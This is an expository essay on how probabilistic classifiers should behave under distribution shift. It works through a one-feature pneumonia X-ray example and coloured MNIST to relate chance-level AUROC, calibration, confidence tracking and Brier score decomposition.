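# What an ideal model should do under distribution shift: chance-level floors, calibration and confidence

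## Predictors, distribution shift and three things to ask of them

A probabilistic predictor is a model that takes in a description of a case and outputs a probability for each possible answer. For example, it might take in a chest X-ray and output an 80% chance of pneumonia. It learns from training data, which consists of past cases with known answers, and then makes predictions for new cases whose answers aren't yet known. The new cases often differ from the old ones. The X-rays may come from another hospital, with older patients and different machines, or from a winter when far more people are ill. The training data comes from the source distribution, and the new cases come from the target distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift.

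Predictors tend to make more mistakes under distribution shift. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review article, cites a survey of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data. Many researchers try to prevent that loss. When it happens anyway, we can reasonably ask three things of a predictor: it should rank cases no worse than chance would, its probabilities should still match how often the predicted events happen, and its confidence should fall when its accuracy falls.

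### Scores, answers and confidence

For a question with two possible answers, the predictor needs to output only one number, the score, which users read as the probability that the label is positive. The label is the right answer for a case, and "positive" is whichever answer the question looks for, here pneumonia. In an example from *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a score that gives a 70% probability of cancer is more useful to a doctor than the single word "cancer".

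The usual rule for turning the score into an answer is to select the more probable option, so a score above 0.5 yields "pneumonia" and a score below 0.5 yields "no pneumonia". Accuracy is the share of these answers that are right. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the answer it selects. It differs from the score when the answer is "no pneumonia", so a patient with a score of 0.1 gets that answer with a confidence of 0.9. With two options, confidence never drops below 0.5. Models that choose among many answers, such as most image classifiers, output one probability per answer, and their confidence is the largest of these.

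### Three kinds of shift

Developers can rarely train a model on exactly the distribution it will meet in use. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy men were hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate blood. A classifier could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly by using age, hormone levels, diet and other factors unrelated to the disease.

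Moving a finished model to a second hospital causes milder versions of the same problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that patients usually differ notably between centres, even when the centres use similar inclusion criteria. Performance can also decline without a move. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use within one healthcare organisation and found that none maintained its validation performance. The decline was more closely associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients.

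Shifts differ in what changes and what stays fixed. With x for the input and y for the label, there are two ways to split up the joint distribution of cases:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose the predictor receives an X-ray and the patient's age, and is trained at a hospital with mostly young patients, then used at one with mostly old patients. If patients with the same X-ray and age are equally likely to have pneumonia at either hospital, only the mix of patients has changed. The predictor may still do badly at the second hospital because its training data contained few old patients.

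Label shift is the converse, in which the labels change in frequency while p(x|y), the inputs typical of each label, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia predictor trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

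A change in how common pneumonia is, by itself, changes what an X-ray implies. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 7% chance of having it (0.008 out of 0.107). If 34% have it, the chance is 80%. Real datasets can differ by this much. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three hospital systems. The share with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.0% in an Indiana network.

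Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), doctors once labelled certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray "bacterial pneumonia" but might label them "COVID-19 pneumonia" after 2020. A model trained on the old labels would then give outdated answers to a hospital that had updated its own. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the shadow example shows, so the two categories overlap unless the definition includes a further condition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term concept shift only when p(x|y) changes as well.

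A concept shift cannot be detected from the inputs alone if their distribution stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat". Because the pictures stay the same, a model that receives only pictures could not detect the change.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever the scores' size. Take five patients with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that the first and the third have pneumonia. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. In five of them the sick patient has the higher score; the exception pairs the sick patient at 0.6 with the healthy one at 0.8. The resulting share, 5/6 or 0.83, is the AUROC: the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted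 as half. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph that yields the same number. Many papers write AUC.)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the ranking is worse than chance, and swapping the predictions for the two answers would make them more accurate (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*).

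Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because their order stays the same. But the new scores are far too low to use as probabilities. They add up to an expected 0.27 pneumonia cases among the five patients, when there are actually two, so the predictor is not calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turns out positive. The same definition applies to confidence, with "correct" in place of "positive". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

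A model in practical use can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model whose AUROC on outside patients was close to 0.90, although only about 61 events occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n cases:

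ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model gives five answers at a confidence of 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. This figure depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bins. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that this makes it sensitive to small test sets.

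A constant predictor is a simple baseline for comparing these numbers. It ignores its input and gives every case the same score, usually the frequency of the positive label in training. If 30% of the training patients had pneumonia, every patient gets 0.3. On the source distribution, 30% of patients with that score do have pneumonia, so calibration is perfect. All patients tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe such predictions as "perfectly calibrated but uninformative".

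### An example with one feature

A toy model shows how these measures change under shift. Half of the patients at a hospital have pneumonia, and the predictor receives only one feature, whether the X-ray came from a portable machine. Staff at this hospital take the portable machine to the beds of very sick patients, so 90% of patients with pneumonia have a portable X-ray, compared with 10% of the others. A predictor that learns this relation outputs a pneumonia probability of 0.9 for a portable X-ray and 0.1 for any other.

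The feature reflects how the hospital works and has nothing to do with lungs. Real models can pick up such cues. When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates, ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within either system, that ranking gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the source distribution but doesn't predict it, or predicts it in reverse, in the target.

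Two other hospitals, where half of the patients again have pneumonia, now use the predictor without retraining it. At one, staff use portable machines more freely, and the feature agrees with the label in only 60% of cases. At the other, staff use the portable machine for routine checks and send suspected pneumonia to the fixed scanner, so the feature agrees with the label in 10% of cases. These are concept shifts, since p(y|x) and p(x|y) have both changed.

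Accuracy and AUROC both equal the rate of agreement, a. A random patient with pneumonia scores 0.9 with probability a, and a random patient without it scores 0.1 with probability a. The patient with pneumonia therefore scores higher with probability a², and the two tie with probability 2a(1 − a). Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of a² + a(1 − a) = a. Confidence is 0.9 for every patient, so all answers fall into one bin and the ECE is the distance between a and 0.9.

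| | Source | 60% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

At each of the three hospitals, exactly half of the X-rays are portable. Half of the scores are therefore 0.9 and half are 0.1, and a person who saw only the scores could not tell the hospitals apart. A constant predictor that outputs 0.5 for every patient would be right half the time at all three hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of zero.

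### Three criteria, and why accuracy does not settle the matter

With these terms, each requirement fits into a sentence.

- The chance floor: the predictor's AUROC on the target should not fall below 0.5 or, where accuracy is the measure, its accuracy should not fall below that of guessing.
- Calibration under shift: among the target cases to which the predictor gives probability p, a share p should turn out positive.
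- Confidence tracking: if accuracy is lower on the target than on the source, average confidence should be lower too, by the same amount in the strict form of the demand and by any amount in the weak form.

The last two resemble what Ovadia and colleagues hoped for before they tested image classifiers on rotated and distorted pictures. They wrote that a model well calibrated on its training distribution would ideally stay so on shifted data, and would ideally become more uncertain when it lost accuracy. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Snoek and Nado (2020) went a little further and asked that uncertainty rise in proportion to the loss of accuracy.

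None of this shows up in accuracy alone. On the 60% target, compare the one-feature predictor with a second model that outputs 0.6 for a portable X-ray and 0.4 for any other. The two give the same answer for every patient, and both are right 60% of the time. But a doctor who takes the first model's confidence at face value expects ten wrong answers in a hundred and gets forty, while a doctor with the second model expects forty and gets forty. (How a model could arrive at 0.6 without any labels from the new hospital is another matter.)

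The same model's confidence can also give more warning of one shift than of another. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested image classifiers on unfamiliar members of familiar categories, such as a species absent from training, and on blurred or otherwise degraded versions of familiar images. They matched the two tests so that accuracy fell by the same amount on both. Average confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the degraded images and by 9.9 on the unfamiliar members.

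Warning of when a model will fail can matter more than a few points of accuracy. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) describe two hypothetical self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night; the other makes fewer mistakes overall, but at random. They judge the first to be safer because a human can take over after dark. Here the warning comes from drivers' knowledge of the system, not from the system's confidence. A model that always fails is also perfectly predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues score predictability together with accuracy.

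## How the three criteria differ and which implies which

Calibration on the target is the strongest of the three criteria. A predictor with calibrated scores cannot rank cases worse than chance. If its scores are also calibrated on the source, its average confidence falls by exactly as much as its accuracy. Neither of the other two criteria guarantees calibration. The proofs use only the definitions, so they hold for every kind of shift, but they do not establish whether a predictor can stay calibrated when the distribution changes.

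### Calibrated scores cannot rank worse than chance

Pick two patients at random from the target hospital, and call the higher of their scores H and the lower L. Suppose H is 0.8 and L is 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, the probability that the first patient is ill and the second healthy is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The difference is 0.5, which is also the difference between the two scores. This holds for any pair:

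H(1 − L) − L(1 − H) = H − L

H − L is never negative, so the higher-scored patient is always at least as likely to be the ill one.

AUROC looks only at pairs in which exactly one patient is ill. If a share r of all patients is ill, a random pair is of this kind with probability 2r(1 − r). AUROC is the share of these pairs that the scores put in the right order, and 1 − AUROC is the share that they put in the wrong order. With E for the average over random pairs:

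AUROC = E[H(1 − L)] / (2r(1 − r))

1 − AUROC = E[L(1 − H)] / (2r(1 − r))

When two scores tie, H equals L and both numerators get the same amount, which counts the tie as half right. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves E[H − L] in the numerator. Now write S and S′ for the scores of two patients drawn independently, so that H − L is |S − S′|. Rearranging gives

AUROC = 1/2 + E|S − S′| / (4r(1 − r))

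The last term is zero if every patient has the same score and positive otherwise. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore proves that the scores are not calibrated on that distribution. (On a small test set, a calibrated predictor can still come out below 0.5 by bad luck, especially if its scores lie close together.)

We can check the formula on the one-feature predictor. At the source hospital, half of the scores are 0.9 and half are 0.1, so the scores of two random patients differ by 0.8 half of the time, and the average difference is 0.4. With r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the formula gives 0.9, as before.

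Several published formulas are versions of this one. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, writes AUROC as a double integral over the distribution of risk in a population. A later article, *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023), calls models of this kind *perfectly calibrated*. For risks spread evenly between a and b, Stern's integral reduces to 1/2 + (b − a)/(12r(1 − r)). Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so the two formulas agree. Stern also shows how much the average risk matters. Risks spread evenly between 0 and 2% give an AUROC of 0.668, while those between 49% and 51% give only 0.507.

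Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, treats scores that take a limited number of values. If the value s_i occurs with probability π_i, and the values run from lowest to highest, then

AUROC = Σ_i π_i s_i [½ π_i (1 − s_i) + Σ_{k<i} π_k (1 − s_k)] / (r(1 − r))

The outer sum must include the lowest value, because patients can tie there too. For equally common scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the full sum gives 0.6, the same as the formula above, while a sum that starts at the second value gives 0.48.

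Tasche calls the result the "implied" AUC because it is computed from the scores without labels. Its accuracy depends on the scores being calibrated. In an artificial example with 17 score levels, Tasche used several methods to adjust a predictor to a new positive rate of 5%. Most of the methods matched that rate, but their implied AUCs ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95, so they could not all have produced calibrated scores.

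For a calibrated predictor, the spread of the scores and the positive rate together determine the AUROC. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when the scores followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1. Halving every risk in the evenly spread population lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.72, though calibration was still perfect. A mediocre AUROC is therefore not evidence of miscalibration if it is above 0.5.

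Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, connect the same quantity to the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Applied to predicted risks, the index measures how far apart the patients' probabilities are and equals 2 × AUROC − 1. One of their models has an AUROC of 0.822 and a Gini index of 0.644.

A weaker condition than calibration also guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, the chance level: the share of positive cases must never fall as the score rises. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proves that the ROC curve is concave exactly when this condition holds. A concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) cannot dip below the diagonal, so the area under it is at least 0.5. Calibrated scores meet the condition because the share of positive cases equals the score. Scores that are all far too high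 or too low also meet it, as long as a higher score never goes with a lower risk.

### Calibrated confidence moves with accuracy

If confidence is calibrated, a share c of the answers given at confidence c is correct. Averaging over all answers gives

accuracy = average confidence

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves the parallel result that the average of calibrated scores equals the share of positive cases.

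When average confidence equals accuracy on both source and target, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% requires the same fall in average confidence. This is the strict form of confidence tracking. Calibration on the target alone does not guarantee this tracking. For example, a model may be underconfident on the source, with 90% accuracy and 80% average confidence. If it is calibrated on the target with 85% accuracy, its average confidence has risen by five points while its accuracy has fallen by five.

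The same equation sets a floor for accuracy. With K possible answers, the probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K. Average confidence is therefore at least 1/K, and so is accuracy if confidence is calibrated. For example, a calibrated classifier with ten classes is right at least 10% of the time.

Calibrated scores guarantee more than calibrated confidence does. If scores are calibrated and there are two options, accuracy equals the average of the larger of S and 1 − S. This is at least as large as both r and 1 − r, so the predictor does at least as well as always giving the more common answer. Calibrated confidence does not even guarantee that AUROC reaches the chance floor. Suppose a predictor gives a pneumonia score of 0.6 to ten patients, all of them healthy, and 0.4 to ninety others, of whom thirty have pneumonia. Its confidence is 0.6 for every patient, and it is right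 about 60 of the 100 (the healthy patients who scored 0.4), so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the group with the higher score is healthier, and the AUROC is 0.43. An ECE of zero, computed from confidence in the usual way, therefore does not rule out a reversed ranking.

### Why the converses fail

The one-feature example shows what each criterion does not determine. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.9 and 0.1 at the source hospital and one of the pairs of scores below at a new hospital. Each pair lists the score for a portable X-ray first, then the score for any other X-ray. Agreement is the share of patients at the new hospital whose feature matches their label.

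| Scores | Agreement | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence | Calibration error | Confidence tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 90% | 0.3 | fails |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.1 | weak form only |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 60% | 0 | strict form |
| 0.5 for all | 60% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | strict form |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 55% | 0.45 | weak form only |
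| 0.51 / 0.49 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 51% | 0.49 | accuracy did not fall |

The predictor in the first row meets the chance floor but neither of the other criteria. Lowering its scores to 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies the weak form of confidence tracking because confidence falls by 20 points, but the predictor is still overconfident because accuracy falls by 30 points. Its scores are calibrated only at 0.6 and 0.4.

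At 10% agreement, a drop in confidence from 90% at the source to 55% is a strong warning. But a doctor might conclude that the answers are little better than coin tosses, when nine out of ten are wrong. Lowering confidence further couldn't fix this, because confidence can't go below 50% with two options, so the predictor would have to swap its answers.

In the last row, the feature separates ill from healthy patients perfectly, but the predictor's scores for the two groups barely differ. The predictor is right every time with a confidence of only 51%. A predictor can therefore rank patients perfectly and still have a calibration error of 0.49.

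Even the strict form of confidence tracking does not imply calibration, because it compares only averages. For example, the new hospital might get a hundred answers, fifty with a confidence of 0.9 and fifty with a confidence of 0.6. Thirty of the first group are right and forty-five of the second. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so confidence has fallen from the source by exactly as much as accuracy. But the calibration error is 0.3, and a doctor who puts more trust in the more confident answers is trusting the ones that are less often right.

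Moreo also proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier, estimating the share of positive cases, or predicting the classifier's accuracy would solve the other two tasks. The proof applies the perfect method to subsets of the data. For example, a method that could predict accuracy on any subset would also work on the patients who share a single score, where it would reveal the share who are ill, which is the calibrated score. Confidence tracking requires the right average only for the target as a whole, so this proof does not conflict with the previous result.

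### Are calibration and discrimination orthogonal?

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, describe calibration and discrimination as "fully orthogonal properties" and give two examples. The constant predictor is calibrated but can't discriminate. A model that returns slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less for every negative one discriminates perfectly, but they call it "maximally miscalibrated". They want separate measures for the two properties and recommend AUROC for discrimination, because recalibration doesn't change AUROC if it keeps the scores in the same order.

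This is sound as advice about measurement. The first three rows of the table have the same AUROC, but their calibration errors range from 0 to 0.3. A calibrated predictor can also have any AUROC from 0.5 to 1, so neither number can replace the other.

Calibration and AUROC are not orthogonal if orthogonal means that one property places no limits on the other. A perfectly calibrated predictor cannot have an AUROC below 0.5, and near-perfect calibration keeps the AUROC close to the value in the formula. Let e be the average gap between a patient's score and the actual share of positive cases at that score. Replacing the scores with the actual shares changes the average difference between two patients by at most 2e, so the AUROC can differ from the value in the formula by at most e/(2r(1 − r)). For example, if half of the patients are ill (r = 0.5) and the average gap is 0.05 (e = 0.05), a predictor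 whose scores imply an AUROC of 0.9 has an actual AUROC of at least 0.8.

Perfect ranking also limits the calibration error. When half of the cases are positive, a predictor that ranks them perfectly cannot have an error above 0.5. The second model of Petersen and colleagues comes close to this limit, so it is about as miscalibrated as a perfect ranker can be. Without perfect ranking the error can be larger, and it reaches 1 for a predictor that gives 0 to every positive case and 1 to every negative one.

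In practice, ranking and calibration sometimes deteriorate together. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud detector in ten configurations, five of which involved a change of dataset. The ECE was at most 0.09 where AUROC was at least 0.94, and between 0.18 and 0.37 where AUROC was below 0.88. A possible reason, illustrated by the one-feature example, is that when a feature loses its relation to the label but the model scores it as before, the ranking gets worse and the scores become too extreme.

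Whether good calibration and good discrimination go together depends on what has gone wrong with a model. They did not when Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four systems that predict solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated worst of the four. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts discriminated better but were poorly calibrated.

### Why a constant predictor can pass every test

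As the table shows, the predictor that outputs 0.5 for every patient meets all three criteria, because the positive rate is 50% at every hospital in the example. A predictor that always outputs 0.3 has a calibration error of 0.2 at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. A predictor that always outputs the positive rate meets the criteria under any shift that leaves that rate unchanged, even though it can't help anyone decide whom to treat.

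The Brier score brings out what is missing. It is the average squared difference between the score and the label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, so lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts. Let q(S) be the actual share of positive cases among those with score S. In the notation of conditional expectations, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) also uses, the split is

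Brier score = r(1 − r) − Var(q(S)) + E[(S − q(S))²]

The first part of the Brier score, uncertainty, depends only on how common positive cases are. The second, resolution, measures how much the actual risk varies between patients with different scores, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The third is the squared calibration error, which forecasters call reliability even though a higher value is worse. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to more than two possible outcomes and to a wider family of scoring rules.

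In the one-feature example, uncertainty is always 0.25. The other parts are as follows, with the source hospital added in the first row.

| Scores | Agreement | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% (source) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
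| 0.5 for all | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The constant predictor has no calibration error and no resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its squared calibration error, meaning it beats the constant. By this standard, the original scores are worse than the constant at the 60% hospital, even though their AUROC is above chance. The 0.7/0.3 predictor performs only as well as the constant.

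Human forecasters can also score worse than a constant forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined one participant in a long-running survey of economists who gave probabilities for a US recession. Two quarters ahead, this person's Brier score was 0.207, while a constant forecast at the actual frequency of recessions would have scored 0.177. The forecasts' slight discrimination lowered the score by 0.013, but their miscalibration raised it by 0.043.

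Resolution does not replace the chance floor, because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes this point about a classifier that gets every label wrong. At 10% agreement, the feature is as informative as at the source, and resolution is 0.16 in both cases. A hospital with enough labelled cases could reverse the scores and get an excellent predictor, but without labels it could not tell that the scores needed reversing.

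This complication disappears for calibrated predictors. Their scores equal the actual risk, so resolution is the variance of the scores, and more spread is better. For ranking, Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the sharper of two calibrated forecasts, the one with probabilities closer to 0 and 1, also discriminates better. A reasonable aim is therefore calibration with as much spread as the information allows.

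### AUROC for labels and AUROC for errors

AUROC can also be used for failure detection, where it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than how well the score separates ill patients from healthy ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this second use as the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) writes it as AUROC_f to distinguish it from the first. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the same symbol and explains that at 0.5 the confidence carries no information about correctness.

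The one-feature predictor's AUROC for labels ranges from 0.9 to 0.1 across the three hospitals, but its AUROC_f is 0.5 at all of them because its confidence is the same for every patient. Even at the source, where it ranks patients well, a doctor cannot use its confidence to pick out the 10% of answers that are wrong.

The Brier score shows the same contrast. *Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) computes it from confidence and correctness instead of scores and labels. With two options, both versions give the same total, which is 0.09 for the predictor at the source. In the version based on labels, this total is an uncertainty of 0.25 minus a resolution of 0.16, while in the version based on correctness it is an uncertainty of 0.09 with zero resolution.

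The proof about ranking applies here too, with confidence in place of the score and "correct" in place of "ill". Calibrated confidence has an AUROC_f of at least 0.5. A lower value means that confidence is miscalibrated, even when average confidence matches accuracy. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the more confident half was right less often, and AUROC_f was 0.30.

However, better calibration does not necessarily improve failure detection. In the extreme case, a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration techniques make it harder to separate correct from incorrect answers, but argues that suitable techniques can help in certain tasks. The proof is compatible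 with both positions because it only sets a lower limit of 0.5, and a miscalibrated model that separates correct from incorrect answers well can be far above that.

Which measure matters depends on the decision. A hospital that can treat only some of its patients needs a good ranking of patients. A hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a radiologist needs confidence that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. It may also need calibrated confidence if it acts only above a fixed threshold. In an example from Li and colleagues, a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, so nobody should act on a confidence below 0.8.

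### Reversed rankings hidden in pooled data

Calibration is defined on a particular distribution, so the guarantee covers only that distribution as a whole. If we combine 500 patients from the source hospital, where the feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases, with 300 from the hospital where it agrees in 10%, it agrees for 450 + 30 patients, or 60% of the 800. A predictor with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on the combined data and has an AUROC of 0.6 there. At the second hospital alone, its AUROC is 0.1 and its calibration error is 0.5.

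Calibration by groups, which Petersen and colleagues adopt as a criterion of fairness, is stricter. Among the patients in each group who have score s, a fraction s must be positive. The proof then applies within each group, so no group can have an AUROC below 0.5. However, someone has to choose the groups and record who belongs to them, and a reversal in an unlisted group stays hidden.

The predictor may also have too little information to be usefully calibrated at both hospitals. A portable X-ray means a 90% chance of pneumonia at one and a 10% chance at the other. If the predictor receives only the type of X-ray, it can be calibrated at both only by giving every patient a score of 0.5. To rank patients better than chance at both, it would also need the name of the hospital.

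## Chance as a floor on discrimination

A coin toss ranks cases with an AUROC of 0.5 on average and needs no training data, so requiring a trained predictor to do at least as well on a new distribution seems modest. The argument for this floor has three premises: a model without useful evidence should be uninformative rather than misleading, a reversed ranking misleads anyone who relies on it, and a constant predictor would do better than a reversed ranking. All three hold in simple cases, but each needs some correction.

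### Lost evidence and reversed evidence

When a feature loses all relation to the label, the first premise holds automatically. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to the portable X-ray machine or the fixed scanner at random. The one-feature pneumonia predictor still outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 there, which are far too extreme. But ill and healthy patients are equally likely to get the high score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

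An AUROC of 0.1 means that a model's scores are still related to the label, but in the opposite direction, as at the hospital where the feature agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of cases. Lost evidence alone would not lower the AUROC that far. In practice, then, the floor restricts models whose evidence has changed sign.

The usual cause is a spurious feature. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the standard example in which most cows in the training photos stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that learns the background does well until it is tested on cows in deserts and camels in meadows. This reversal can happen under covariate shift, without any concept shift. The animal's shape still determines the label, so a photo of a cow on sand has the same right answer in both distributions,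 and only the mix of photos has changed. But the relation between background and label has reversed, and the background is the only evidence this classifier uses.

### Who is misled, and by how much

Suppose the hospital with 10% agreement can treat half of its patients and chooses those with the higher scores. It treats everyone who had a portable X-ray, but only 10% of the patients with pneumonia. Treating a random half would have included 50% of them.

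AUROC covers the whole ranking, though, and a user may rely on only part of it. For example, a model might score 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, giving ten of the ill patients 0.9, all the healthy ones 0.46, and the other forty ill patients 0.45. The AUROC is 0.2, but a hospital that admitted the ten highest-scoring patients would fill every bed with an ill patient. A hospital with sixty beds would admit ten ill patients and fifty healthy ones, while random selection would include thirty ill patients on average. An AUROC below 0.5 guarantees only that the model does worse than chance at some cut-off.

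The same example is a problem for the third premise. Any constant predictor beats these scores on AUROC, but the scores have a better Brier score (0.23) than a constant 0.5 does (0.25), because the ten very good scores outweigh the ninety that are slightly out of order. But if a predictor outputs only two values, as the one-feature model does, and its AUROC is below 0.5, its Brier score is always worse than that of a constant set to the target's positive rate. In both cases the scores are miscalibrated, so there is something to repair.

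Flipping the scores of a reversed ranking turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, so the ranking is valuable to anyone who knows it is reversed. Knowing that takes labels from the target, and how many depends on the strength of the reversal. If the feature agrees with the label in 10% of cases, a hospital that checks three patients and follows the majority will decide correctly whether to flip the scores 97% of the time. At 45% agreement, it needs about 270 patients to be right 95% of the time.

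### Coloured digits

The best-known demonstration of a reversal uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label of a random 25% of images. Someone who recognised every digit would therefore match the final label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green, so that the colour agreed with the final label in 90% of images in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set.

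Networks trained in the ordinary way, to minimise error on the combined training data, classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images correctly. Networks that saw only greyscale versions scored 73.5% and 73.0%. So the digits' shapes were enough to score well above 50%, and the first networks fell below it on the test images because they relied on colour.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for the colour, so the best predictor can be computed exactly. Across the two training sets, the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive label is 0.94 if both bits indicate it, 0.65 if only the colour does, 0.35 if only the digit does and 0.06 if neither does. The colour therefore always indicates the more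 probable label. The table compares this predictor with one that uses the digit alone.

| | Digit only | Digit and colour | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training | 75% | 85% | 50% |
| AUROC in training | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Brier score in training | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, colours reversed | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| AUROC, colours reversed | 0.75 | 0.145 | 0.5 |
| Brier score, colours reversed | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

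(Kamath and colleagues use a squared loss that is twice the Brier score, so they report 0.985 for the second predictor on reversed colours and 0.5 for the constant.)

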